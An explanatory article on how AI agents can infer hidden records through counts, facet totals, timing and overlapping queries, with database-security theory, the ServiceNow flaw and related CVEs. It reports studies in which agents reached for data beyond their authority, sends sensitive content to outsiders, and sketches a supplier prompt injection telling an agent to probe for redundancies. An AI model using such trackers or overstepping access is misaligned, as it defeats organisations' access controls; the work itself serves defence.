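# How AI agents can infer hidden data from counts, result limits, rankings and timing

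## What an agent can learn without reading the data

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools and reading what they return. A tool is a function that a developer has connected to the model, such as a document search, a database query or a calendar. Organisations that deploy agents usually set access rules, which limit the records that each user, or an agent working for that user, may read. These rules control which records a tool may return, but not always which records it uses to compute its answer. An answer computed partly from forbidden records can reveal that they exist, how many there are and sometimes what is in them. Database researchers call this the inference problem and were already working on it in the 1970s. It has become more important with agents because an agent may query a tool dozens of times during an ordinary job, with nobody watching each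 step.

### Agents, tools and permissions

*The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), a paper on data disclosure through agents' tools, describes tool use in the usual terms. A tool specification gives the model the tool's name, a plain-language description and the arguments it accepts. The model then writes a tool call, a structured request that picks a tool and fills in the arguments. Ordinary software executes the call, and the result, called the tool observation, is added to the text the model reads before choosing its next step. The loop repeats until the agent finishes the task or runs out of steps. The agent gets all its information about a company's files from these observations, apart from what its user has told it.

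Permissions apply when an agent calls a tool. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three terms that people often confuse. Authentication establishes who is making a request. Authorization determines whether the rules allow that request. Access control is the mechanism that expresses and enforces the rules, for instance by attaching permissions to job roles. This is harder with agents because the person who set the task, the model that chose the action and the software that holds the password may all be different parties, and somebody has to decide whose authority each call uses.

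Suppose an engineer asks an agent to collect everything their company knows about a delayed product. The engineer has permission to read 600 of the 1,000 documents in the company's store, and the agent has the same permissions. The other 400 include payroll files, board minutes and a plan for redundancies in the engineer's own department. The permissions work perfectly, so the agent never receives a line from any of the 400.

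The search tool, however, uses one index of all 1,000 documents, because a shared index takes fewer resources than a separate one for each employee. It finds the matches, drops those the engineer isn't allowed to read and returns the rest. Other features of the response, such as the total count, the order of the results, the delay or a page with too few results, may still depend on the 400 hidden documents. A feature like this is called a side channel, because it is observable and depends on hidden data but is not the data the system is meant to return.

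### Existence, size and content

Suppose the agent learns that a document it cannot open matches the word "redundancy". The engineer now has good reason to think that jobs are at risk, which is most of what the company wanted to keep quiet. This is an existence leak. Many records are sensitive because their existence is the secret, such as a disciplinary file under a particular employee's name or a draft contract with a rival firm. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in agents, describes attacks of this kind on document-search systems. They are called membership inference, and the attacker uses ordinary queries to decide whether a particular document is in the collection.

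Denning and Schlorer point out in their 1983 survey, *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases*, that a count of zero always discloses something, because it shows that nobody in the database has the property in question. An engineer who could confirm that no redundancy plan exists would also learn something the company had not chosen to announce.

A size leak reveals how much hidden data there is. Forty hidden documents about redundancies suggest that a programme is well under way, while a single one might be a consultant's memo. A hidden folder that triples in size in a week suggests that a decision is near.

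A content leak reveals what a record holds, even if none of the record's text is shown. Denning and Schlorer give the example of an engineering department with only one female professor. If the university releases the total salary of the department's professors and the total for the men, anyone can work out her salary by subtracting the second from the first. If the totals were 1,240,000 and 1,150,000, for example, her salary would be 90,000.

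These kinds of leak overlap. Testing whether a hidden document matches one word reveals only whether a match exists. But an agent that can test one word can test others, and the answers for a series of sites, departments and months together give it a fair idea of what the document contains. Before dismissing an existence leak as minor, a designer should check how specific a user's queries can be.

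### Noninterference: a test with two companies

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) gives a way to test whether a tool leaks without guessing what a reader might deduce from it. Guessing can't settle the question, because a cleverer reader could always deduce more. The paper treats a system as a machine that takes commands from many users and shows each user some output. One group of users is noninterfering with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees.

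The formal version works by deletion. Let *w* be any sequence of commands, each labelled with the user who issued it, and let out(*w*, *u*) be what user *u* sees after the whole sequence. Now strike out every command that came from group *G* and call the remainder *w* without *G*. Group *G* does not interfere with *u* if

out(*w*, *u*) = out(*w* without *G*, *u*), for every possible *w*.

In Goguen and Meseguer's first example, other people may create, fill, edit or delete a file, and the system keeps telling user *u* that no such file exists. Military computing adopted the idea early, for systems in which people with a high clearance must leave no trace visible to people with a lower one. SRI, where the two worked, credits noninterference with giving such policies a formal basis.

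For a store of documents, it is easier to compare two states of the data than two histories of commands. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2007) restated the test in that form in *On the Correctness Criteria of Fine-Grained Access Control in Relational Databases*. For example, two companies, Alder and Birch, have the same 600 readable documents. Alder's 400 hidden documents include the redundancy plan, and Birch has a catering contract in its place. The engineer's agent is in one of the two companies. If every tool returns the same thing in both, whatever the agent asks, the agent cannot tell which company it is in, and nothing about the plan has leaked. If the search returns "2 of 3 matches shown" at Alder and "2 of 2" at Birch, the agent can tell them apart with one query.

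In symbols, let *P* be the policy that fixes what a user may see, and write *D* ≡ *D*′ when two databases agree on everything that *P* permits. Let *A*(*D*, *P*, *Q*) be the system's answer to query *Q*. The system is secure if, for every policy, every query and every such pair of databases,

*D* ≡ *D*′ implies *A*(*D*, *P*, *Q*) = *A*(*D*′, *P*, *Q*).

Because the condition covers every pair of companies, it protects the number of hidden documents as well as their existence. A third company with the same 600 readable documents but only 350 hidden ones would also have to look the same to the agent, so a line such as "1,000 documents searched" fails the test. A company may reasonably decide that the total is harmless. It then lists the total in the policy as permitted information, and the test compares only companies with the same total.

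The condition concerns single queries, but Wang and colleagues prove that it is enough to cover any series of them. If each answer is the same at Alder and at Birch, any calculation on those answers has the same inputs and so gives the same result. This holds however long the series is, even if the user chooses each query based on earlier answers. A designer who can establish the property for each answer therefore does not need to anticipate combinations of queries.

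A search tool that returns nothing to anyone is perfectly secure, so it passes the test, but it is useless. Wang and colleagues therefore also require the system to return nothing false and to return as much as the other two requirements allow. They concede that the last requirement may be hard to meet in practice.

The test depends on what counts as an answer. Goguen and Meseguer assume that their output function includes all the information the system gives a user. In the database version an answer is only a table of results, so the test would miss the difference if a search returned identical tables at Alder and Birch but took visibly longer at Alder. Anyone who applies the test to an agent's tools has to count the delay, the error text and the size of the reply as part of the answer. The 2007 proof also covers only reading, and an agent that can create or edit records may learn from the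 effects of its own changes. *Strong and Provably Secure Database Access Control* (Guarnieri, Marinovic and Basin, 2015) gives a definition for that case, in which an attacker can alter both the data and the permissions and can reason about how the database reacts.

### Guesses, readable hints and talkative colleagues

Suppose the engineer's agent knows that the company lost its largest customer in the spring, that competitors have cut staff, and that firms in this position often do the same. It concludes that a redundancy plan probably exists. It may well be right, but it would have drawn the same conclusion at Birch, where there is no plan, so the tools have leaked nothing. A language model brings a great deal of general knowledge to every query, and this still matters because it can turn a tiny difference in an answer into a firm conclusion. In *NCSC Technical Report 005*, a 1996 guide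 from the US National Computer Security Center, Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues list common knowledge and common sense among the information used to make inferences, along with the existence or absence of data. They add that many researchers left such outside knowledge out of their models, although a real adversary would use it.

A harder case is a readable document that gives the secret away. Suppose the minutes of an engineering meeting, open to all staff, mention "the headcount review due in March", and the agent infers the plan from them. This isn't a leak under the two-company test either, because the test gives Alder and Birch identical readable documents, so Birch has the same minutes. The comparison is admittedly artificial, since nobody at a real company without a plan would have written that sentence. This case marks the limit of what counts as a leak, and Goguen and Meseguer explicitly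 set aside the inference of unauthorised information from authorised information. The fault lies with whoever let all staff read the minutes, and no change to the search tool would fix it.

An engineer can also learn about the plan from a colleague in human resources who may read it, asks an agent to summarise it and forwards the summary. This can happen even when the engineer's own tools work correctly. Goguen and Meseguer note that users can get information outside the system, but do not try to model this. Wang and colleagues consider users with different permissions who pool their results. They prove that the guarantee still holds when none of these users was entitled to tell Alder from Birch. Pooling does not violate the guarantee if one of them was. Two engineers who are not cleared to see the plan therefore cannot learn about it by comparing results from a tool that passes the test.

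### Broken permissions, covert channels and prompt injection

Inference is easy to confuse with more familiar failures, such as broken permissions. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes a broken permission in which an agent searches by similarity of meaning and returns text from a restricted salary file, because the search never checks the user against the file's access list. Adding that check fixes the problem. In the engineer's company, the search already checks each document, but the total at the top of the results still depends on the plan. Ashby and colleagues write that inference does not result from the penetration of a security mechanism. The distinction can be less clear in real products. The ServiceNow flaw, for example, exposed counts of protected records to users who could not open them.

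A covert channel has a sender, which leaks data through something never intended to carry information. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants to be sure that it cannot pass the data to the program's owner. Blocking files and messages is not enough. The program could encode a few bits, or tens of bits, in the bill it sends, which Lampson called a legitimate channel because a bill is meant to convey information. It could also use a covert channel by varying its load on the machine, so that another program running at the same time can read the signal from the slowdowns. Because the sender cooperates, the two programs can agree on a code that gets the data through reliably, as long as the load has any effect on the other program's speed.

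Nothing inside the store is deliberately leaking the redundancy plan, so the engineer's agent has to interpret whatever the search tool reveals by accident. The same response delay could leak information accidentally or be used to send it deliberately, so closing a side channel often closes a covert one too. For a customer who can tolerate some leakage, Lampson's less demanding remedy was to limit how much information a channel can carry.

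Prompt injection, which is also distinct from inference, uses text planted in material that an agent reads to make the agent follow an outsider's instructions. Surapani and colleagues treat it as a way around authorization, in which untrusted content is given the user's authority. Injection changes what the agent tries to do, while inference concerns what the agent can find out as it does it, and an attack can use both.

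### Who wants to know

Noninterference does not depend on who chose the queries or why, but both matter a good deal for judging risk and for choosing defences other than a perfect tool.

The oldest case is the curious user, here an engineer who has heard rumours and sets the agent to investigate them. Security researchers call such a person "honest but curious", a phrase Lahjouji and Colaco use for someone who follows the system's rules while trying to learn more than they should. The engineer could have done the same by hand, but the agent works faster and will try forty variations of a search if needed.

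An agent may also probe for hidden data without being asked to. If asked only about the delayed product, it might notice that the search reports more matches than it returns, suppose that the missing ones might explain the delay, and try to find out what they contain. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested this inclination with 648 tasks, each offering a permitted way to finish and a tempting shortcut outside the agent's authority. None involved an attacker. Across 13 models and 25,207 runs, the models that completed at least 90% of their tasks overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 92% of tasks and overstepped in 57% of runs. Llama 4 Maverick overstepped in only 3% of runs, but it completed just 27% of tasks, so the low rate looks more like a failure to act than restraint. Overstepping was generally unnecessary, since at least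 one run succeeded without a violation in 86% of the tasks analysed.

Cao and colleagues call the benchmark a stress test and warn against reading its rates as the frequency of overreach in ordinary use. Their setup also differs from the engineer's company. Their agents overstepped by calling tools that would return the forbidden data, with only policy and professional norms to stop them, whereas the company's store technically blocks access. The experiment is therefore evidence that capable agents reach for more data than they should, but it doesn't show how well they infer data they can't access. It is still relevant to the company because the agents were tempted by incidental remarks in a tool's output, phrased as observations and never as orders, and a stray count of unseen results is a similar kind of remark.

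An agent may also reveal what it has worked out to people other than the person who set the task. Baek, Noh and colleagues gave three agents 12 routine office tasks, with no attacker, in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, a joint test by the Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes in June 2026. One task was to send another company a summary of a meeting, using notes that also discussed suing that company. Between 15% and 58% of runs were both fully correct and fully safe, depending on the agent, the set of tasks and the institute's test environment. Those agents had read the sensitive material directly, but an agent that had only deduced the redundancy plan could just as innocently mention it in a status report that the engineer's whole team might read.

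Injected text lets someone without an account exploit the agent. Suppose a supplier sends a specification that is stored among the 600 readable documents, and a paragraph in it tells the agent to find out whether the company is planning cuts and include the answer in its next message to the supplier. Through the agent, the supplier gains the engineer's permissions and anything the search tool reveals about the other 400 documents. This attack depends on the agent sending data outside the company, so the company can limit it by controlling where the agent may send data. That control doesn't stop the curious engineer, who reads the agent's findings on a screen inside the building.

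## Exact counts of records the agent cannot open

Many search tools return a count of the matching records along with the records themselves. If a tool counts matches before it checks permissions, the engineer's agent can search for "redundancy" and the name of the engineer's department, receive no documents but a total of one, and conclude that a hidden document contains both terms.

The total is informative because the agent chose the filter, which sets the conditions a record must meet to be counted. If the agent can choose any filter, it can test almost anything about the hidden records by checking whether the total is zero. Some search tools also break the total down by category, for example 12 matches in finance and 3 in legal. These breakdowns, called facet counts, give the agent a filtered total for each category without it having to ask.

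### How much a count can reveal

In information theory, one bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities. A yes-or-no answer provides at most one bit on average, so ten such answers can distinguish at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possibilities. A count between 0 and *n* has *n* + 1 possible values, so it provides at most log₂(*n* + 1) bits. For the company's 400 hidden documents, the limit is log₂ 401, or about 8.65 bits per count.

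That larger figure applies to the whole collection. Each document adds one or zero to the count, so if the documents are unrelated, a count gives at most one bit about the redundancy plan.

The limit also gives the smallest number of yes-or-no answers needed to be sure of finding out a hidden fact. The figures in the last column below are for a tool that allows each user 20 queries a day.

| Hidden fact | Possibilities | Fewest answers needed | Time at 20 queries a day |
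|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a redundancy plan exists | 2 | 1 | Under a day |
| A salary on a 256-point pay scale | 256 | 8 | Under a day |
| A nine-digit identity number | 1 billion | 30 | 2 days |
| 1,000 random letters and spaces | 27 to the power of 1,000 | 4,755 | 238 days |

Rate limits, which cap the number of queries in a given period, therefore protect long texts much better than short facts. No workable rate limit can hide the existence of the plan, because one answer is enough to reveal it. Even a limit of twenty queries a day would hamper an agent that needs dozens for an ordinary job. Long texts are also less safe than the last row suggests, because real prose is far more predictable than random letters and language models are trained to predict it. Facet counts weaken rate limits further, since a results page with ten of them gives ten answers to one query. The limit should therefore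 apply to the number of counts returned, not the number of requests.

These minimum figures assume that each answer halves the remaining possibilities. An agent can do that with a range filter, for instance by asking whether a salary is above a certain amount. If the tool accepts only exact values, the agent has to guess them one at a time, which could take up to 255 guesses for the pay scale and almost a billion for the identity number.

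### The ServiceNow flaw

ServiceNow sells a cloud platform that large organisations use for IT support, customer service and personnel administration. *Count(er) Strike* (2025), a report by the data-security company Varonis, describes how the platform's record counts exposed data that its access rules were supposed to protect.

An access rule in ServiceNow can contain four conditions, which the platform evaluates in this order: the user's role, security attributes such as the user's department, the data in the record, and the result of a custom script. The user has to satisfy all four, but a condition that an administrator leaves empty restricts nobody. A user who failed the role or attribute condition got a blank page with a message that security constraints prevented access. A user who failed the data or script condition got a page that showed the total number of matching records and how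 many rows security constraints had removed. The total was accurate even when the list was empty.

The difference arises because ServiceNow evaluates data and script conditions after it retrieves records from the database, and by default it reports the number retrieved (Bachrach, 2026, *Protect Your ServiceNow Instance from Inference Attacks*). The total changed when users filtered the list, so Varonis' researchers could work out what a hidden field contained by repeatedly narrowing the filter. In one demonstration, they used an account with limited permissions to obtain credentials for production servers. A simple script could automate the process without a language model, but an agent with a tool that read these lists would have received the same totals during ordinary work.

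Varonis found that hundreds of tables in a typical installation showed the total by default. Anyone whose account had minimal access to one of these tables could exploit the leak. Some organisations also let outsiders create their own accounts. This setting is rare, but Varonis found it at several Fortune 500 companies. Links between tables extended the leak to records in other tables. Varonis said the leak did not affect fields with their own access rules, but Bachrach points out that such a rule may hide a value and still let users filter on it.

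Varonis reported the flaw to ServiceNow in February 2024. According to SC Media's *ServiceNow issues CVE for high-severity ACL bug* (2025), ServiceNow released patches in September 2024 and March 2025. An update in May 2025 tightened customers' access rules. On 8 July 2025, ServiceNow published the flaw as CVE-2025-3648 in the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities. In its description, reproduced in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD, *CVE-2025-3648*), ServiceNow acknowledges that under certain configurations even people who had not logged in could infer data. OpenCVE (2025) lists a severity score of 8.2 out of 10, based entirely on the loss of confidentiality.

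Varonis knew of no exploitation before the patch, and ServiceNow told SC Media that its investigation had found no inappropriate access to the systems it hosts. This is only moderately reassuring, because each request in such an attack is an ordinary request for a filtered list. Bachrach writes that detecting the attack involves finding many nearly identical requests from one account, which at scale requires automated analysis.

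### Repairs and their costs

One of ServiceNow's fixes, described in *Query ACLs*, is a set of access rules for queries, separate from the rules about what a user may read. A range rule controls conditions that cover a span of values, and a match rule controls conditions that name an exact value. In the documentation's payroll example, employees can see only their own salary and have no reason to search for colleagues who earn between two amounts, so a range rule blocks that search. The rule also restricts sorting by salary, which could otherwise reveal the order of colleagues' pay without showing any amounts.

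ServiceNow describes exact-match conditions as safe because they fetch specific records. That is reasonable for a nine-digit identity number, but if a field has four possible values, such as the stage of a disciplinary case, an agent can work out the value in at most three guesses. Administrators also need a match rule for such fields.

Range rules disrupt ordinary work because people constantly filter records by date or amount. Bachrach advises against using them on fields such as the date a record was created. Reynold (2025) reported in *New ServiceNow Security ACL Updates*, a thread on ServiceNow's forum, that the May 2025 update added 23,000 rules to one customer's system. One of the customer's reports listed 35 active tasks for a user but showed only 5, with an error, when the user opened it. The customer had to add rules for five fields that the update had missed. Elalami (2025), a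 ServiceNow consultant, created two date fields and found that the platform ignored range conditions on them and warned that it had dropped part of the query for lack of access. ServiceNow's *Xanadu Patch 9* release notes describe a bug in which the platform ignored range filters even on permitted fields and listed every record. An agent that overlooks such a problem will mistake the results of a broader query for the ones it requested.

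ServiceNow's other main fix changes which records the database counts. *Security data filters* describes conditions that the platform adds to a query before running it, so that restricted records never leave the database. In the engineer's company, the database would search only the 600 readable documents. The total would be the same at Alder, which has the redundancy plan, and at Birch, which doesn't, whatever filter the agent chose. Range rules can't guarantee this, because they leave the hidden records in the count and only limit queries about them.

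Security data filters also hide the note about removed rows. Hiding the note alone would achieve little, because an empty list beside a non-zero total also reveals that rows were removed. Without the note, honest users get no warning that a list is incomplete and may report a partial figure as the full one.

A badly designed filter can hide records from people who need them. In implementation advice published in January 2026, ServiceNow employee Skowronek gives the example of a filter that limits users to support tickets assigned to them or their group. Because the filter applies to everyone, it may also stop employees from seeing tickets they submitted. Filters can also slow the database. *Security Data Filters in ServiceNow* (2025), a guide on the company's forum, says the platform's tool for measuring this effect rates it as critical when a filter more than doubles a query's running time.

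Skowronek therefore recommends filters for the simple 80% of cases and ordinary access rules for the complicated 20%. This makes sense for performance, but rules that depend on a record's data still run after the database has retrieved it, so totals in the complicated cases may still leak.

Security filters also have gaps in coverage. ServiceNow's *Locations of default security filters* lists reports, exports and the platform's AI search among the places where filters apply automatically. Developers who write their own queries may have to turn the filters on, which is easy to forget when building a custom tool for an agent. A filter on one table also does not apply when a user reaches the same records through its parent table, unless an administrator adds a filter there too.

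This leaves customers a lot of work, and many apparently haven't done it. Bachrach, who works for the security vendor Reco, wrote in May 2026 that Reco's researchers had confirmed the leak in ServiceNow's recent Australia release and that most customers' systems were vulnerable. Bachrach gives no figures to support "most", and Reco sells a product that detects the attack. Still, the claim is plausible, because the filters protect only tables where somebody has set them up.

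### Hidden fields that still accept filters

Directus, a system for managing database content, had a similar problem with individual fields. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-64748* (2025), versions before 11.13.0 replaced sensitive values with asterisks but still let users search them. If a search returned a record, the user knew the value behind the asterisks matched the search. This worked even without a displayed total, because the user could see whether the list was empty.

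GitLab Advisory Database's *CVE-2026-35442* (2026) describes a later flaw in Directus, which masked a field in ordinary results but not when a user asked for its minimum or maximum. Because a minimum or maximum is an actual value from some record, these queries disclosed secrets such as access tokens without any need for inference.

A defence that inspects queries has to cover every route to a protected field, because missing one is enough to leak the data. Flaws in Parse Server, open-source software that stores data for apps, show how hard this is. NVD's *CVE-2026-31872* (2026) describes one, fixed in March 2026, that let users filter or sort by parts of a protected field and so learn its value through a series of yes-or-no answers. GitLab Advisory Database's *CVE-2026-30962* (2026) covers another from that month, which affected all deployments because the software did not check every part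 of a query for protected fields. OSV's *CVE-2026-32098* (2026) describes a third, in the live updates that the software sends when a record matching a user's conditions changes. The arrival of an update could confirm a guess about a protected field, even though the update did not include the field.

It is hard to tell how common these flaws are, because the catalogues have no settled category for them. MITRE's standard list of software weaknesses has an entry for using statistics to infer confidential information, *Exposure of Sensitive Information Through Data Queries*. But MITRE is considering withdrawing the entry because it is unclear and may be misunderstood, and suggests that many such cases are failures of authorization. OpenCVE lists the ServiceNow flaw under a different category.

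### A total that ignores the query

Even a fixed total, such as the line "1,000 documents searched", may do harm, although the agent can't use it to probe a particular topic. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-67717 Detail* (2025), any logged-in user of ZITADEL, software that manages user accounts and logins, could see the total number of users, regardless of permissions. This revealed nothing about individuals, but the entry notes that the number may be sensitive in some contexts. A start-up, for instance, may not want a competitor with a trial account to know how many customers it has. ZITADEL's developers treated the flaw as a vulnerability and fixed it. It received a score of 5.3, well below ServiceNow's 8.2.

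The total also becomes more informative if the agent can check it repeatedly. The engineer's agent can read 600 documents, so it can subtract those from the total to track how many are hidden. If that number rises from 400 to 430 the day after a board meeting, the agent learns roughly what it would have learned by filtering on the date. GitLab Advisory Database's *CVE-2026-33429* (2026) describes an extreme version in Parse Server, where users could see when a protected field changed but not what it contained. According to the advisory, knowing when a true-or-false field changes is equivalent to knowing its value.

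A separate total for each folder or project is riskier still, because choosing a folder filters the records. A single total for a large, mixed store is much safer, especially if the company rounds it to the nearest hundred and updates it once a quarter. If the company wants to offer filtered totals that include hidden records, it can't keep them all exact. It will have to withhold small counts or add random noise, for example.

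## Minimum group sizes and how overlapping queries defeat them

The simplest way to withhold small counts is to set a minimum group size, a rule database researchers call query-set-size control. A query set is the set of records that match a query's conditions. In a database of *N* records, the administrator chooses a threshold *k*, and the tool gives a statistic only if the query set has between *k* and *N* − *k* records.

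The upper limit blocks the kind of subtraction that revealed the female professor's salary. Suppose the engineer's company has 100 employees, and its agents have a tool that reports headcounts and total pay for groups of staff, but never an individual's salary. With *k* = 5, the tool answers only about groups of 5 to 95, so an agent cannot work out the legal director's salary by subtracting everyone else's total pay from the company's total.

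The same subtraction works inside a department. Legal has 12 staff and a payroll of 840,000. Without its director, it has 11 staff and a payroll of 748,000. The tool allows both queries, and the difference, 92,000, is the director's salary. AWS's *Considerations and limitations*, part of the manual for an Amazon service that lets companies analyse one another's data, gives almost the same example and says that applying a threshold to each query does not address the problem.

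### Trackers

A tracker is a set of permitted queries whose combined answers reveal the answer to a forbidden one. The legal example uses an individual tracker, which splits the description of one person into two parts, here "works in legal" and "is the director". The agent asks about everyone who fits the first part, then about everyone who fits the first part but not the second. The headcounts are 12 and 11, so only one person fits the full description.

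An individual tracker can also reveal other facts about the director. Suppose the agent asks how many legal staff are either not the director or on the redundancy list. An answer of 12 means the director is on the list, and 11 means the director is not.

If legal had only three staff, the tool would refuse all these queries. The agent could then add an unrelated group, such as the 20 people in sales, to each query, and the subtraction would cancel it out. *The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) calls this padding a mask. It also shows that the method is limited, because it needs a description that fits exactly one person and a new tracker for each person.

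Their general tracker removes both limits. Let *T* be any group with between 2*k* and *N* − 2*k* members, which in this company means between 10 and 90. The 60 people who work at headquarters would do. For any group *C* that is too small to ask about,

count(*C*) = count(*C* or *T*) + count(*C* or not *T*) − *N*.

Everyone is either in *T* or outside it, so the two queries together count all 100 employees once and the members of *C* a second time. Subtracting *N* leaves the size of *C*. The agent can find *N* by adding the counts for *T* and not *T*. The identity also works for pay, with the company's total payroll in place of *N*. Here it is with some invented figures:

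| Group | Staff | Total pay | Tool's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | 60 | 3,900,000 | Answers |
| Other sites | 40 | 2,100,000 | Answers |
| Headquarters or the legal director | 60 | 3,900,000 | Answers |
| Other sites or the legal director | 41 | 2,192,000 | Answers |
| The legal director | 1 | 92,000 | Refuses |

The first two rows give a company of 100 people with a payroll of 6,000,000. Adding the next two rows together and subtracting the company totals leaves 60 + 41 − 100 = 1 person, whose pay is 3,900,000 + 2,192,000 − 6,000,000 = 92,000.

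The condition on the size of *T* keeps every query within the limits. A forbidden small group has at most 4 members, so adding it to a group of up to 90 gives at most 94. *T* needs at least 10 members so that the rest of the company has at most 90. Once the agent has the company totals, each forbidden count or payroll takes two more queries, whoever it concerns. If a group is too large to query, the agent applies the identity to everyone outside it.

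Denning and colleagues prove that a general tracker always exists if *k* is no more than a quarter of *N* and the records fall into at least 2*k* + 1 distinguishable classes. With *k* = 5, 11 classes are enough, so a company with 11 departments is certain to have a tracker. Trackers are easy to find, because any condition met by between 10% and 90% of the staff works. Denning and colleagues cite Jan Schlorer's calculation that often more than 99% of possible query sets are trackers if every value in a category is equally common. Real categories are less even, and the researchers concede that nobody had made a definitive study of real databases, but an agent that guesses wrong wastes only a query or two.

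Raising the threshold gives little extra protection. A value of *k* from 26 to 33 would rule out a general tracker in this company, but a pair of groups called a double tracker could do the same job with at most seven queries. At 34, the tool would answer queries only about groups of 34 to 66 people, which would exclude most departments, and individual trackers would probably still exist.

Restricting the kinds of query allowed is not enough either. Wang, Wijesekera and Jajodia (2003), in *OLAP Means On-Line Anti-Privacy*, studied business-analysis systems that give totals only over ranges, such as staff aged 30 to 40 with 5 to 10 years' service. Once an attacker has found a suitable neighbouring range, a tracker takes two more queries than there are fields, so four for age and service. With two fields, a tracker always exists if the threshold is at most a ninth of the records.

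### Limits on overlap

The two legal queries have 11 people in common, so one response is to refuse any query that shares more than *r* records with an earlier one. Dobkin, Jones and Lipton (1979), in *Secure Databases*, worked out how much protection this gives. If every query covers exactly *m* records and the user knows nobody's salary in advance, finding one salary takes at least

1 + (*m* − 1)/*r* queries.

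To isolate one person, the agent has to cancel out everyone else, so each of the others must appear in at least two queries. If each query covers *m* people and any two queries can share at most *r*, the first query leaves *m* − 1 people to cancel, and each later query can include at most *r* of them. With groups of ten and an overlap of one, the agent needs at least ten queries. The paper also gives a method that works in 19 queries if the database has at least 91 records.

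*Security-Control Methods for Statistical Databases*, a 1989 survey by Adam and Wortmann, includes a small example of how overlapping queries can reveal one person's data. Applied to the company, suppose the tool gives the total pay of four groups: Ann and Bob; Carl and Dee; Ann, Carl and the director; and Bob, Dee and the director. No two of these groups share more than one person. Adding the last two totals and subtracting the first two leaves twice the director's pay. The survey notes that few users would know exactly who is in each group. However, an agent that can read the staff directory would have this information.

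To prevent the attack completely, the administrator also has to cap the number of queries. Dobkin and colleagues show that the two limits together can protect a database. With groups of ten and an overlap of one, the administrator could allow only nine queries until the data changed, which is too few for most agents' work.

Limits on overlap also block many legitimate queries. Adam and Wortmann point out that a hospital could not release figures both for all its patients and for those receiving a particular treatment. Denning and Schlorer dismissed the method as being of no practical interest, because a single total for the whole database would rule out most later queries.

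Google nevertheless built a version of it into Ads Data Hub, a service that advertisers use to measure their campaigns. In an example from Google's *Difference checks*, one report shows 400 users for a campaign and the next shows 401, so the service drops that row from the second report. If the totals of the two reports are too similar, it drops the entire second report. The service compares the individual users behind the figures, so small changes in the data between two runs can trigger the checks. Google therefore advises customers not to run several queries that end on the current date.

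Google's *Privacy checks in Ads Data Hub* now describes these checks as a legacy alternative to adding noise and says they often lead to "significant and unpredictable data redaction". This redaction would affect agents more than most users, because agents rerun queries after errors and refresh the same reports every day.

### Auditing past queries

An auditor keeps a record of the queries it has answered and tests whether a new answer, combined with the old ones, would reveal one person's data. Denning and Schlorer describe an early version called Audit Expert, developed by Chin and Özsoyoğlu. It treats each salary total as an equation and stores it as a row of a matrix with a column for each employee. In the simplest case, the row has a 1 for everyone the total includes and a 0 for everyone else. Before answering a new query, Audit Expert works out what a user could derive by adding and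 subtracting rows. If any result has a single non-zero entry, the user could calculate that person's salary, so Audit Expert refuses the query.

For example, the row for legal has twelve 1s and the row for legal without its director has eleven. Subtracting the second row from the first leaves a single 1 in the director's column, so Audit Expert would answer whichever query came first and refuse the other. It would stop a general tracker for the same reason. It could still release both the payroll for all staff and the payroll for women, which a strict limit on overlap would not allow.

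The main drawback is that updating the matrix takes a number of steps proportional to *N*². That is roughly 10,000 steps for the company's 100 employees and a trillion for a database of a million customers. Adam and Wortmann therefore consider the method suitable only for small databases. They report a faster method for totals over a range, which takes time proportional to *N* as long as there have been fewer than *N* queries.

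Audit Expert prevents a user from calculating a salary exactly, but not from estimating it closely. It will also give the combined pay of the director and one deputy, so the deputy can subtract their own pay to find the director's.

Counts cause a different problem, since Audit Expert was designed for sums of values that could be any size. Suppose an agent asks how many of the 12 legal staff are on the redundancy list and the answer is 12. A single query has revealed the status of everyone in the department, without any subtraction. A minimum group size of 5 would not prevent this either. Wang, Wijesekera and Jajodia note that controlling inference from yes-or-no values, such as whether someone is on the list, is computationally very demanding.

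The order of the queries also affects which ones an auditor allows, and a bad order can leave very few that it can still answer. According to the 2003 paper, this would be common in business analysis, where people fetch totals in large batches and use only a few of them. After a few rounds, the auditor might refuse all their further queries. Agents work similarly, requesting broad breakdowns before they decide what to look at. An auditor that keeps a separate log for each user will also fail to detect users who pool their answers. Its refusals can reveal data too.

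### Answers from random samples

Under all these rules, the user still decides exactly which records each query covers. Denning, in *Secure Statistical Databases with Random Sample Queries* (1980), proposed removing that control. For each query, the database keeps each matching record with probability *p* and computes the statistic from the records it keeps. The choice of records depends on how the query is written, so repeating a query gives the same answer. But a query for everyone in legal and a query for everyone in legal except the director would draw different samples, and the first might not include the director, so subtracting the answers would mostly show how the samples differed.

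For a group of *n* records, the typical relative error in a reported frequency (its root-mean-square value) is

√((1 − *p*)/(*np*)).

With *p* = 0.5, the error is 10% for a group of 100 and 29% for the 12 people in legal. With *p* = 0.9375, the errors fall to 2.6% and 7.5%, respectively. The answers are therefore useful for large groups and poor for small ones.

Denning tested the method, with *p* = 0.9375, against 50 tracker attacks on each of three simulated databases. The attackers' estimates of a frequency were wrong by an average of 2.22 times the true value in the database of 100 records, and 7.59 times in the database of 1,000 records. A tracker isolates one record by subtracting large numbers, so even a small error in those numbers can be larger than the true result.

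Sampling still needs a minimum group size to protect very small groups, because when *p* is high, the sample for a group of one will usually contain that person. An attacker can also average out the errors by asking the same question in different words, since each version draws a new sample. For a group of *n* records, finding a frequency to within one record takes about 15*n*(1 − *p*)/*p* versions, which is more than 450 for a group of 30 with *p* = 0.5 and about 100 for a group of 100 with *p* = 0.9375.

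Denning thought numbers like these would be impractical for someone working by hand, but warned that "a computer might be able to subvert the control". An agent suits this task because language models are good at rewording questions. A limit of 20 queries a day would stretch 450 queries over 23 days, but without a limit an agent could finish them in one session.

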